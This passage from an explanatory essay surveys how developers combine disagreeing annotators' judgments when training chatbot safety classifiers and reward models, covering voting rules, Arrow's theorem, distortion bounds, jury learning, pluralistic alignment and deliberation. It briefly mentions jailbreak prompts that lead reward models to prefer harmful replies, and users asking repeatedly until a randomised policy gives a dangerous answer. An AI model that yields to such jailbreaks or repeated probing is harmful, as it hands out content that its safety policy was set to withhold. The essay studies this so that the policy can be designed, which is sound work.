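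If the developer leaves out the refusal, only one comparison remains, and the full answer wins it by three to two, even though no annotator has changed their mind.

There is a good case for either result. Three of the five annotators prefer the full answer to each alternative. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many of them think a good rule should always choose it. The full answer also wins whether or not a refusal is among the options. The case for the warned answer is that nobody ranks it last, while two people think the full answer is worse than a refusal. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability over narrow majority support, and mention the standard complaint that it rewards blandness. For a safety policy, broad acceptability is often worth some blandness.

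Rankings can't show which result does more good, because different ratings can produce the same rankings. Suppose each person could rate replies from 0 to 1, and the full answer is worth 1 to the three people who prefer it to the warned answer and 0 to the other two. If the warned answer is worth 0.9 to the three and 1 to the two, its average is 0.94, higher than the full answer's 0.60. With the same rankings, the warned answer could instead be worth only 0.2 to the three and 0.3 to the two, which would lower its average to 0.24.

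### What the developer puts in the comparisons

The result depends on how often refusals appear. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, the replies used for comparison can come from any source, such as a model that sometimes refuses. Against refusals, the warned answer's win rate is 40 points higher than the full answer's. Against the other replies it is 10 points lower, if a comparison between two replies of the same kind counts as half a win. The warned answer therefore scores higher only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the sampled replies. Two developers could hire the same five annotators and end up with different chatbots because one started from a model that refused more often.

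Near-duplicate replies distort the scores in the same way, because a language model may phrase one answer in twenty ways and another in two. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. It requires the developer to first choose how to measure the similarity of two replies.

Some developers have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward model to those labels replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the lock-picking case, this changes the winner to the full answer, which wins both of its contests.

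Siththaranjan and colleagues give conditions under which the standard method ranks replies by their average value to people. Roughly, the values people assign must vary around the average in the same way for every reply. This condition fails when one reply divides people much more than another, and replies near the boundary of a safety policy tend to be divisive.

They also studied pooling in a real dataset, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, where half of the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and one on everything, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one on 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 4%, and the combined model on 25%. Using the harmlessness model alone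 was no solution, because it judged helpfulness no better than chance. But a developer who pools the two halves gets a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody chose.

### Majority cycles

Choosing whatever the majority prefers in each comparison would give the full answer its win, but sometimes majority preferences have no winner. Suppose there are three annotators:

| | First | Second | Third |
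|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Full answer | Warned answer | Refusal |
| Annotator 2 | Warned answer | Refusal | Full answer |
| Annotator 3 | Refusal | Full answer | Warned answer |

Two of the three prefer the full answer to the warned one, two prefer the warned answer to the refusal, and two prefer the refusal to the full answer. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority goes round in a circle. (Annotator 3 might think that a chatbot should either refuse or treat its users as adults.)

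No set of scores can match these circular preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why with the same two-to-one splits. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply must score log 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than another for the model to predict that two-thirds of people prefer it. Adding the three leads around the circle would put a reply about 2.08 points ahead of itself, which is impossible. The reward model's best fit is to score all three replies equally and predict 50% for every pair.

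It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Dong, Yu and Poupart cite a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that the probability of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. Such results depend on how preferences vary. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majorities don't cycle if everyone judges the options along one shared scale and likes each option less the further it lies from their favourite. Many safety questions come close to meeting this condition, since replies run from permissive to strict, and some theorists hope that deliberation brings people closer still. Annotator 3 doesn't meet it, because they rank the middle option last.

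A reward model that makes finer distinctions between answers encounters more preference cycles. If a model can't distinguish the full answer from the one with a warning, it has only two options to rank. Two options can't form a cycle, but the model also can't learn whether people prefer the answer with the warning. In experiments on three real datasets of preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, Dong, Yu and Poupart often found that an intermediate level of detail gave the best overall fit.

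### What Arrow's theorem says

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that trouble of this sort isn't peculiar to one rule. In its standard form, his theorem is about rules that take a ranking of all the options from each of a finite number of voters, at least two, and return one collective ranking, possibly with ties. If there are three or more options, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

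- It gives a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks a above b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- The collective order of a and b depends only on how each voter orders a and b.
- There is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the two of the five annotators who like the warned answer best move the refusal from second place to last, the full answer has 8 points and the warned answer 7. This reverses the order of those two answers, even though no annotator has changed which of them they prefer.

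With the same numbers, the two annotators could gain by lying. Suppose they like the warned answer best and the refusal least. If they rank honestly, the full answer wins, but if they pretend to prefer the refusal to the full answer, they get the warned answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this incentive from the Borda count. Switching to another rule doesn't remove it in general, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule which picks a single winner from three or more possible ones, without using chance or making anyone a dictator, sometimes rewards a false ranking. An isolated annotator who sees random pairs and doesn't know how her colleagues vote will struggle to exploit this. A coordinated group could do so more easily, for instance by marking a refusal as better than any reply it wants to keep out.

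Arrow's theorem applies to reward models, though it is easy to overstate. A reward model's scores rank replies, so if the data consist of people's rankings, or comparisons derived from them, no loss function can satisfy all four of the theorem's conditions, however much computing power is used.

It applies only to rankings, not to ratings that record how strongly people feel. If annotators rated every reply from 0 to 1, and a 0.7 meant the same thing for all of them, ranking replies by their average rating would satisfy the natural counterparts of all four conditions. The difficulty is making one person's 0.7 comparable with another's. The first condition also requires a result for every possible set of opinions, including ones a developer may never encounter. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) make a related criticism of classical voting theory, whose guarantees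 usually cover the worst case and ignore how preferences are distributed in real data.

The theorem still allows some rules to be better than others. Letting one expert decide everything satisfies the first three conditions, but few people would prefer that to a Borda count. Copeland and Borda both violate independence, but only Copeland always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one. A developer can compare rules by which condition they break, how often they break it, and who loses when they do.

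### Axioms that reward models break

Reward models can fail even the mildest requirement, unanimity, for reasons unrelated to Arrow's theorem. Unanimity means that if every annotator prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply scores higher. The Borda count always meets this requirement, and so does a reward model that can give each reply any score. But real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one reply's score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the simplest such model, which adds up weighted features, can rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator.

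Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this happens using an example with one annotator. A reply's score is a weighted sum of two features, and the total size of the weights is limited. The annotator cares mostly about the second feature and a little about the first. Replies a and b differ a great deal on the first feature and not at all on the second. Reply c differs from b only slightly on both, and the annotator prefers c. The model gains most by getting the large differences between a and the other two replies right, so it puts nearly all its weight on the first feature. It then scores b above c, even though its only annotator prefers c. With several annotators, the same failure can occur without an explicit limit, because their disagreements can restrict the weights in much the same way.

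Larger models don't automatically avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their weights. These proofs show that bad cases exist but not that they are common, and unanimity among many annotators is rare anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy find the problem more pressing when the "voters" are a handful of written principles. A reply could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher score.

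They also found a partial fix. Under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum model respects unanimity if comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly and the two replies always differ by the same amount. Real data are never that uniform, but a developer could move towards this by collecting more comparisons of kinds that are rare in its dataset. Even perfectly uniform data do not guarantee a stronger axiom, pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices in all the pairs form one. In the lock-picking case, the majority ranks the full answer first, the warned answer second and the refusal last, but the standard method puts the warned answer above the full answer.

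A result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) seems to solve this problem for RLHF. As Dong, Yu and Poupart summarise it, RLHF does satisfy pairwise majority consistency and choose Condorcet winners if only one annotator labels each comparison, as in many datasets. The assumption helps because the "majority" for each pair is then one person, and if the labels contain no cycle, some set of scores agrees with all of them.

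But a reward model can agree with the recorded labels without agreeing with the population. If the developer picks one of the five annotators at random for each of the three lock-picking comparisons, the full answer wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. The three labels form a cycle 24% of the time, even though the five annotators' majority preferences don't. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts judged by different people, so in effect it pools their opinions even if no two of them saw the same pair. The result of Xiao and colleagues is most reassuring where annotators largely agree.

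### How much average welfare can be lost

Another way to judge a method is by how well off people are under the replies it selects. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and that a method should maximize the average value. A method's distortion is the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average, while a distortion of 4 means that it can achieve as little as a quarter of it.

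They also assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β sets how closely choices follow values. If β is 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time, and someone whose values for the two replies differ by only 0.1 picks the one they value more 62% of the time.

Some loss is then unavoidable. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 20% of users value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0, while the other 80% value the grant information at 0 and other content at 0.1. If β is 5, the pooled comparisons split almost exactly 50–50, even though the grant information has an average value of 0.20 and the other content only 0.08. Users who care a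 lot can do little more than choose the grant information every time, so the larger group's weak preference is enough to offset theirs.

When each person contributes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

with a large number of options. One alternative to RLHF, called Nash learning, achieves exactly this figure. For the Borda count they prove an upper limit equal to the square of it. In terms of the share of the best average that people are sure to get:

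| β | Best guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Proven minimum for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

Guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because almost certain choices show which reply each person prefers but hardly anything about how much they care. Some hesitation helps show how much they care, since people hesitate more when the difference is small.

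RLHF can do far worse than the Borda count when the developer also keeps the trained chatbot close to its starting behaviour, which is standard practice. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in this setting where RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two replies in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. In their construction, annotators almost always see each of two replies next to a popular third one. The reward model scores the two by how they fare against the third and gets their relative order badly wrong. The starting chatbot hardly ever produces the third reply, so training selects between the other two using these misleading scores.

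This is a serious warning about comparisons that don't resemble what the chatbot writes, but weaker evidence against RLHF as such. The construction depends on a mismatch between the replies in the comparisons and the starting model's replies, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be without one. A developer can reduce the mismatch by drawing the comparisons from the model it is about to train. Worst-case figures are also a poor guide to typical losses. In the lock-picking case, Nash learning selects the full answer, and whether that raises or lowers average welfare depends on ratings that nobody collected.

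Average welfare is a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, because people with the most extreme views would gain the most influence. A developer may want the strong preferences of low-income students to count for more, but not those of users who strongly want a chatbot to insult their neighbours.

### Building a different rule into training

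Nash learning replaces the single score with a model that predicts which of two replies people prefer. It aims to train the chatbot to answer in a way that no alternative would beat more than half the time. For a single prompt, this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which may choose among several options at random. If there is a Condorcet winner, the chatbot always gives that reply. In the three-annotator cycle, it gives each of the three replies a third of the time.

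The mixture reflects a tie accurately, but it is awkward for a safety policy because one user would get lock-picking instructions while another with the same question would get a refusal. When a prompt has a Condorcet winner, as many do, the method behaves like any other majority rule.

Another approach keeps the scores but changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's. The penalty is 1.3 if the model scores the preferred reply one point lower than the other, and 10 if it scores it ten points lower. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes penalties that level off. One of them, Soft Kemeny, is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(d/τ)), where τ is a small positive number. It never exceeds 1, so each comparison the model gets wrong adds about 1 to the total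 penalty, however large the error. As τ shrinks, minimising the loss amounts to the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. A second loss, Soft Copeland, imitates the counting of majority wins.

The main rules give these results in the two examples:

| Rule | Five annotators | Three-annotator cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard training) | Warned answer | Three-way tie |
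| Copeland | Full answer | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | Full answer | Three rankings tie |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | Full answer | Each reply a third of the time |

An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial preferences among five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. The standard loss often missed the Condorcet winner, and Soft Kemeny always found it. These results confirm the mathematics, but a reward model for a chatbot has to score replies it has never seen, which the experiments don't test. Because Soft Kemeny's penalty levels off, training also does little to correct the comparisons that the model gets most badly wrong. In their summary of the rules, they mistakenly describe Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner and yet sometimes passing over a majority's first choice. Both can't be true, since an option that most people rank first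 beats every other.

### Protecting the worst-off group

All the rules so far let a large group outvote a small one. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), cited by Gölz and colleagues, argue that RLHF may follow the majority's preferences and ignore a minority's. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model for each group and train the chatbot to make the lowest group score as high as possible. In symbols, the goal is the behaviour π that maximises min(R₁(π), R₂(π), …), where each R is one group's average score.

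If the warned answer is worth 0.9 to the three lock-picking annotators and 1 to the other two, this rule chooses it, because the full answer is worth 0 to those two. The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar idea famous by arguing that inequalities should benefit the worst off. The rule suits cases in which a small group bears most of the harm, such as the Pell Grant example.

The rule can also let a tiny group determine the response. Suppose 99% of people value the full answer at 1, the warned answer at 0.9 and a refusal at 0.15. The other 1% value a refusal at 0.2 and both answers at 0.1. The lowest score is 0.1 for either answer and 0.15 for a refusal, so the chatbot refuses. Each person in the small group gains 0.1, and everybody else loses at least 0.75. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum score for every group and choosing the response with the highest average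 among those that meet it, but it would have to justify the minimum it chose.

Comparing groups' scores also poses a technical problem, because Bradley-Terry fitting determines only the gaps between replies. A developer could add five points to every score for one group without contradicting any data, and that group might no longer be the worst off. Before comparing groups, the developer has to set a common zero, for example by scoring every reply relative to a refusal. It also has to set the size of a point, because a group whose members agree with one another will have larger gaps than a group that is split. Both choices can change which group the rule protects.

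Ordinary preference data may not contain the information needed to protect the worst off. Halpern and colleagues report that a developer with only one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A rule that protects the worst off should treat these populations very differently. In some mathematical models, two comparisons per annotator are enough, provided that the developer records which answers came from the same person. This small change to data collection lets the developer use several rules that can't be applied to pooled, anonymous comparisons.

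### Choosing between the rules

The theory is well ahead of the practice. It shows which rule the standard method approximates and that the rule can matter a great deal. Gölz and colleagues' case for Nash learning is a proof about worst cases. Halpern and colleagues list several training methods built on the same idea, but their results for it are also mathematical. None of this work tests whether people who disagree about a safety policy would find one resulting chatbot fairer than another.

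Before replacing its training method, a developer can measure how much the choice of rule matters. It could ask 50 people to rank the same four replies to a few hundred contested prompts and rate how strongly they feel, then work out which reply each rule would choose. Where the rules agree, the standard loss is adequate. Where they disagree, the developer can use the ratings to see whether the Borda winner or the majority's winner does more good on average, and which group is worse off as a result. It should then repeat the calculation without the refusals. If many of the winners change, the share of refusals in its training comparisons is part of its safety policy and should be chosen deliberately.

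## Keeping more than one answer

All the rules so far reduce a panel's judgments to one label or score, without accommodating the people on the losing side. A developer can instead leave the disagreement unresolved. It can record how the annotators split and let the system act on that split, or choose whose judgment applies only once the model is in use. It can also give users and communities different defaults, within limits that none of them can change.

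### Storing the split

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer. For the evasive reply, as first labelled, it is 45% unsafe and 55% safe, where the majority label was just "safe". Training a classifier on soft labels takes almost no new machinery. If s is the share of annotators who said "unsafe" and q is the classifier's predicted chance of "unsafe", the usual loss is

loss = −s × log(q) − (1 − s) × log(1 − q)

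This is smallest when q equals s. The majority label sets s to 0, so training pushes the prediction towards 0, as if nobody had objected. The soft label pushes it towards 0.45. Training on all 100 labels separately has the same effect, since their average loss is the same formula. (Ali and colleagues also got their largest fall in toxicity from unmerged ratings.)

A soft label from a small panel is a rough estimate. If the true share is 45%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 annotators and 22 points with five. These errors largely average out over thousands of similar replies, so labels from small panels can still train a decent classifier, but they are too imprecise to settle what a developer should do about one particular reply.

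Published preference data often leave out annotator disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet the major public preference datasets have either a single annotator per example or one merged label. HelpSteer2's makers first released only the average of five annotators' scores and added the individual scores later.

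Reward models can keep a distribution too. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influenced an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who she is or which instructions she had. A standard reward model merges all of this into one score. Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates how likely each possible score is for each reply.

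Suppose a jailbreak prompt has two possible replies. The harmful one would score +4 with annotators told to reward helpfulness and −3 with those told to reward harmlessness, while a refusal would score 0 with both. If the two groups are equal in size, the harmful reply averages 0.5 and ranks above the refusal. Ranking replies by the low end of their score range puts the refusal first instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on hh-rlhf, a dataset that mixes the two kinds of instructions. Their method detected the conflict without data on which instructions applied to which comparison, and ranking by the low end significantly reduced how often the reward model ranked jailbroken replies higher.

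Cautious ranking is still a rule for settling disputes, and it favours whoever gives the lowest scores. If a tenth of annotators strongly dislike frank answers about sex or drugs, a chatbot trained this way may avoid frankness with everyone.

### Choosing a jury at the moment of use

A soft label of 45% doesn't show who objected. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made this complaint in *Jury Learning* and built a system that keeps every annotator separate. They tested it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

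The system works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet. It joins a language model, which reads the comment, to the kind of recommender system that predicts which films a viewer will like. The predictions draw on the annotator's own past ratings and on those of people with the same gender, race, politics and so on.
2. The operator describes who should fill the seats of a jury, 12 by default. One seat might go to a Black woman and another to a conservative.
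3. The system picks annotators at random who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages, which keeps a few odd juries from deciding the result. A median of 1 or more means "toxic".

The operator can see how many of the juries disagreed with the verdict, and the smallest change in the juries' makeup that would reverse it. The makeup can also depend on the comment, for instance by including more women when a comment is about women.

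The number of jury seats each group gets can determine whether the evasive reply passes. Suppose the operator draws jurors from the 100 annotators, keeps their original labels, and counts votes instead of averaging ratings. With eight seats for group A and four for group B, close to the panel's mix, about a quarter of juries have a majority for "unsafe", so the reply passes. With six seats each, just over half do, so the system blocks it.

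On new comments, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement. Among the racial groups tested, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

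Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the original dataset and non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. But the jury system was also more accurate than the standard classifier, so some of the changes may not have resulted from the moderators' choices. A jury with the same make-up as the dataset would have been a better comparison than the standard classifier.

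The "jurors" are also only predictions about real people. Most of those people had rated just 20 comments, and none had agreed to judge later ones or heard another juror's reasons.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) later generalised the idea by proposing tests in which a model must satisfy a stated jury under a stated welfare rule. The rule can range from the jurors' average to the position of the worst-off juror. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) changed how jurors are described. It replaced the statistical portrait of an annotator with a "value profile", a short text that a language model infers from the annotator's ratings. The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in those ratings, and groups formed from similar profiles predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups.

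This fits with PluriHarms, where tailoring predictions to individuals improved them. It also suggests filling jury seats by values. For example, an operator could reserve three seats for people who put protecting children first, without guessing which demographic group they belong to. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a cluster that predicts ratings well may not correspond to any real community, and recommends checking the cluster's description with the people in it.

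### Three kinds of pluralistic model

A jury still returns one verdict, but a chatbot that writes whole answers has more options. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for it to handle a question on which people disagree. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone specifies it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

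Coverage and validity measure how well an answer shows the range of people's views. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. If people hold four views and a chatbot lists five, three of them real, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. Padding the list can raise coverage, but it lowers validity.

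This is the least studied of the three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* surveyed 70 works and found only four that tested it against the views of a defined population, and none that did so for separate countries or subgroups. Researchers have started to measure it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes one benchmark that uses human judgments to score coverage and another that compares answers with opinions from public discussions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several views, which an earlier system did by combining several models. But someone must decide which views are reasonable, and a badly chosen range makes fringe claims appear as credible as well-supported ones.

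Sorensen found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at adopting other people's subjective judgments. But when he trained models on over 40 datasets in which the right output varies with the person or context, they improved at both following instructions and adopting a specified perspective.

A model can respond to steering and still get a group's perspective wrong. Suppose 80% of group B object to a reply, and a model predicts 40% when the prompt names no group and 99% when it names group B. The model counts as steerable because its error has fallen from 40 points to 19, but it now treats the group as nearly unanimous. A good test therefore includes questions on which the groups agree, to check that naming a group doesn't change the prediction. Correct verdicts also don't show that a model has the perspective right. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models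 made decisions for organisations. In one domain, the models' outputs were about equally accurate, even though the models differed widely in how well they followed the organisation's reasoning.

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with a population's, before and after the models' alignment training. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, with 0 meaning an exact match. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 (13B) and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma (7B), but barely changed for GPT-3. The trained models concentrated on fewer answers than people did.

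Newer studies outside safety labelling find the same weakness. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran experiments from operations management on 11 models. The models often got the direction of an effect right, but none matched the spread of human decisions, though larger models generally came closer. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated security surveys, repeated runs of a model gave nearly identical distributions that still differed from the human one, so a developer can't take a model's consistency as a sign of accuracy. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models matched people's fairness judgments best where people already agreed, and developers need the least help with those cases.

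Extra training can improve the match. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, got models to match human answers on new questions in the same domain, but the models sometimes got worse elsewhere, for example by becoming less creative. A model can also match the overall answers perfectly and still make large errors about particular groups. If it predicted objections to the evasive reply from 60% of group A and 10% of group B, it would get the total of 45% right but be wrong about which group objects more.

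### When the system has to pick

An essay on gun control can give three views, but a filter between a chatbot and its users must either block a reply or pass it. Showing several answers also fails when the harm falls on somebody other than the reader. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, the chatbot can't respect both sides of the argument by giving the address along with the case against giving it.

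Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents. A developer could enforce one label and record how the annotators split and why some objected. This doesn't help the losing side now, but it lets the developer find these cases when it revises the policy.

Short of a final yes or no, a reply with a soft label of 45% unsafe leaves several courses open:

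| Response | Where it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Severe harm, or harm to other people | 55 in 100 lose a reply they consider safe |
| Answer with a warning | Mild harm that an informed reader can avoid | Readers learn to ignore frequent warnings |
| Ask a question first | Cases that depend on the user's purpose | Honest users lose time, and others lie |
| Send to a person | Rare, serious cases that can wait | Delay, and the reviewer's own values decide |

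The label alone isn't enough to choose between these. A joke and a recipe for a nerve agent might both divide a panel 45 to 55, but a developer should treat them very differently because the recipe's worst outcome is far more severe. The developer needs a separate estimate of how bad the harm would be and who would suffer it. It also needs cut-off points like the thresholds discussed earlier, but with more than two outcomes, such as a warning from 25% and a refusal from 60%.

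The policy could also treat the label as a probability and refuse at random 45% of the time. Like labelling by one randomly chosen annotator, this gives each side influence in proportion to its size but treats identical requests differently. It also disappoints more people than the majority's choice does. If the policy always allows the reply, 45% of readers get an outcome they disagree with. If it refuses at random, a reader who accepts the reply has a 45% chance of a refusal, and one who objects has a 55% chance of seeing it, so on average 49.5% of readers (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) get an outcome they disagree with.

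The lottery offers little protection either, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can ask again. If each attempt is independent, five attempts will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues themselves advise against random variation where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A distribution is useful for learning what people think but poorly suited to deciding what a model should do in each case.

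### Different defaults within fixed limits

Many disputes don't need a common answer. One person may want a chatbot that swears and another may not, and neither has to put up with the other's choice. Sorensen and colleagues favour systems that users can adapt within an acceptable range, which excludes some options, such as hate speech, for everyone. A developer could set fixed limits for everyone, let a community such as a school or a patients' forum choose defaults within them, and let users adjust those defaults as far as the community allows.

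*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats such personalisation as a form of steering. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* distinguishes it from pluralism, because a system can predict one user's wishes well without representing the disagreement in a population. The distinction matters for a safety policy because a user's wishes settle only questions that affect nobody else.

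The evasive reply is a hard case because personalised safety can let users opt out of rules that exist to protect somebody else. If "object to hateful remarks" were a setting, the people who make hateful remarks would turn it off, and they are the ones the objectors had in mind. Many of the objectors in group B may care that the chatbot lets other people's hatred pass, and may not care what it tells them personally.

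A developer can answer this by sorting rules according to who bears the harm. Users could control how graphic a description of surgery is, since they are the ones who read it, but they could not switch off a ban on helping to harass a neighbour. The hateful remark falls between these cases. In a private chat, a developer might reasonably leave the response to the user, but only if it thinks that silence doesn't encourage hatred that later reaches others. The 35 remaining objectors dispute this. In a shared chat, where members of group B may be reading, the community's default should override the individual's setting.

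Group defaults raise a different worry because they assign people opinions based on who they are. After the corrections, 13 people in group A and 22 in group B objected to the evasive reply. If the developer used a permissive default for group A and a strict one for group B, 21 of the 100 people would get the default they didn't want: the 13 objectors in A and the eight people in B who accept the reply. With one permissive default for everyone, 35 would. Group defaults therefore give fewer people the wrong setting, but the chatbot would have to ask for or guess each user's group, and the eight would find that it had assumed their views from their identity. Letting people choose a setting by its content avoids this. The choice of general default would still matter, because people who never open the settings would keep it.

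Critics of jury learning complain, correctly, that it only moves the dispute from what counts as toxic to who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could leave out a relevant group or seat racists, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions the platform should answer for. They reply that a choice of jurors at least replaces a mix of annotators that nobody chose. They want operators to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try other ones. This helps when most reasonable juries would reach the same verdict, because critics can then check that their preferred jury would have agreed. When changing two seats changes the verdict, as it does for the evasive reply, publication shows the public how much depends on the operator's choice but gives them no reason to accept that choice.

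Somebody must also set the outer limits on what users can adjust. Adjustable defaults leave fewer questions that need one answer for everybody, but these include the most serious ones. Individual settings can't resolve them, because the limits protect people from what other users would choose.

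## Having people deliberate before they judge

Some limits have to be the same for every user, so the developer still needs a single answer to its hardest questions. It can have the annotators discuss a case before letting the majority decide, which gives them a chance to change their minds after hearing each other's reasons. Without that discussion, a vote records only what they thought when they first read a reply.

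Suppose five annotators check a reply, and only one knows that a harmless-looking phrase in it is a slur. She loses the vote four to one, and her label looks just like a mistake. If she can explain the phrase to the others, all five may call the reply unsafe. No aggregation rule could have produced that result, because her label doesn't contain what she knows about the phrase.

Discussion also exposes ordinary errors. The ten annotators who judged the user's hateful remark instead of the chatbot's evasive reply would probably have noticed their mistake if a colleague had asked them what the chatbot did wrong. Discussion can help sort the remaining disputes too. After the corrections, 35 of the 100 annotators still objected to the reply. If members of group B explain why a chatbot's silence sounds like agreement to them, some people in group A may change their minds. If nobody on either side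 does, the developer has stronger evidence of a value disagreement than the labels alone could give.

There is also a moral argument for deliberation. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* holds that people affected by a policy should have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. A vote doesn't give the losing side either of these. But a right to discuss a policy is weaker than a right to decide it, and a company can let people discuss its policy while making every decision itself.

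### Running a session

The annotators should label the contested replies privately before they meet, since otherwise nobody can tell what the discussion changed. They also need a briefing with the rule, the replies in dispute and the best arguments for each verdict. Participants in Stanford's Deliberative Polls get balanced information and can question experts, according to the university's Freeman Spogli Institute.

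People then talk in small groups. In half an hour, each person can speak for an average of six minutes in a group of five, but only 90 seconds in a group of 20. A facilitator keeps the discussion on topic, makes sure everyone has a turn, and asks for reasons when people give only a verdict. She shouldn't reveal which label the company expects.

After deliberating, each person gives a final judgment alone. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) hid everyone's revised answers until the whole group had finished. They also let people answer "irresolvable" instead of choosing a label. Participants chatted in writing under invented names such as "Joyful Joliot", which hides accents and job titles.

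The last step is to record any remaining disagreement. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a project that kept two separate labels for unsettled cases. "No consensus" meant that the annotators couldn't agree, while "cannot say" meant they agreed that nobody could tell, for instance because the answer depended on who was speaking. More context might settle a "cannot say" case, but a "no consensus" case may need a decision about values. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discuss their disagreements, and a senior researcher supplies the label if they remain divided. A developer who copies this should store both annotators' labels along with the senior researcher's.

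### Experiments with annotators

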